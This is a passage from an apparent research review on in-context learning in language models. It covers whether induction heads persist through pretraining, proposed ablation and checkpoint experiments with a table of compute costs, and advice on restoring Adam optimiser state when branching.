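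Evidence from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is mixed. Structural ICL faded in the BERT checkpoints that Anand and colleagues studied, but induction heads seem more durable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that they form very early in pretraining in models of any size that have several heads and at least two layers. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) removed induction heads from trained language models. This harmed the models' ability to repeat a list in order after a few examples more than removing random heads did.

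Induction heads therefore still contribute to ICL after pretraining. But an ablation at the end can't show whether they were more important earlier, or whether stored associations have taken over in cases where both would work. To find out, researchers would need to run the same tests at many points during pretraining.

The interventions that best separate the explanations were done on small networks trained on artificial tasks. They include slowing one circuit, changing the kurtosis of the tasks, making the matching drawings identical and holding the norm fixed. It is unknown whether any of them would have the same effect on a language model.

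Public checkpoints reduce the computation for some of the tests enough to make them practical. The table gives rough estimates of the computation needed for a model trained on 300 billion tokens, assuming that processing a token without training takes a third as much computation as training on it.

| Test | Example | Share of the original training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts, or ablation of one set of heads | 10 million tokens at each of 150 checkpoints | 0.2% |
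| Transplants between checkpoints | 10 million tokens for each of 100 pairs | 0.1% |
| LLC estimates | 4,000 steps of 100,000 tokens at 20 checkpoints | 3% |
| Freezing, slowing or changing weight decay partway through | Three branches of 15 billion tokens | 15% |
| New width, starting weights or training data | One complete run | About 100%, more for a wider model |

The test prompts should be run first, because the more demanding tests are useful only if a fade has been measured. One set of prompts could contradict facts the model learns during pretraining, as in the Flip test, and another could use invented names with no stored answer, as in the ICL test.

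When branching from a checkpoint, the experimenter should restore the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, because restarting Adam without them disturbs training. If a public release doesn't include them, the experimenter should also restart an unmodified branch without them and compare every intervention with that branch.
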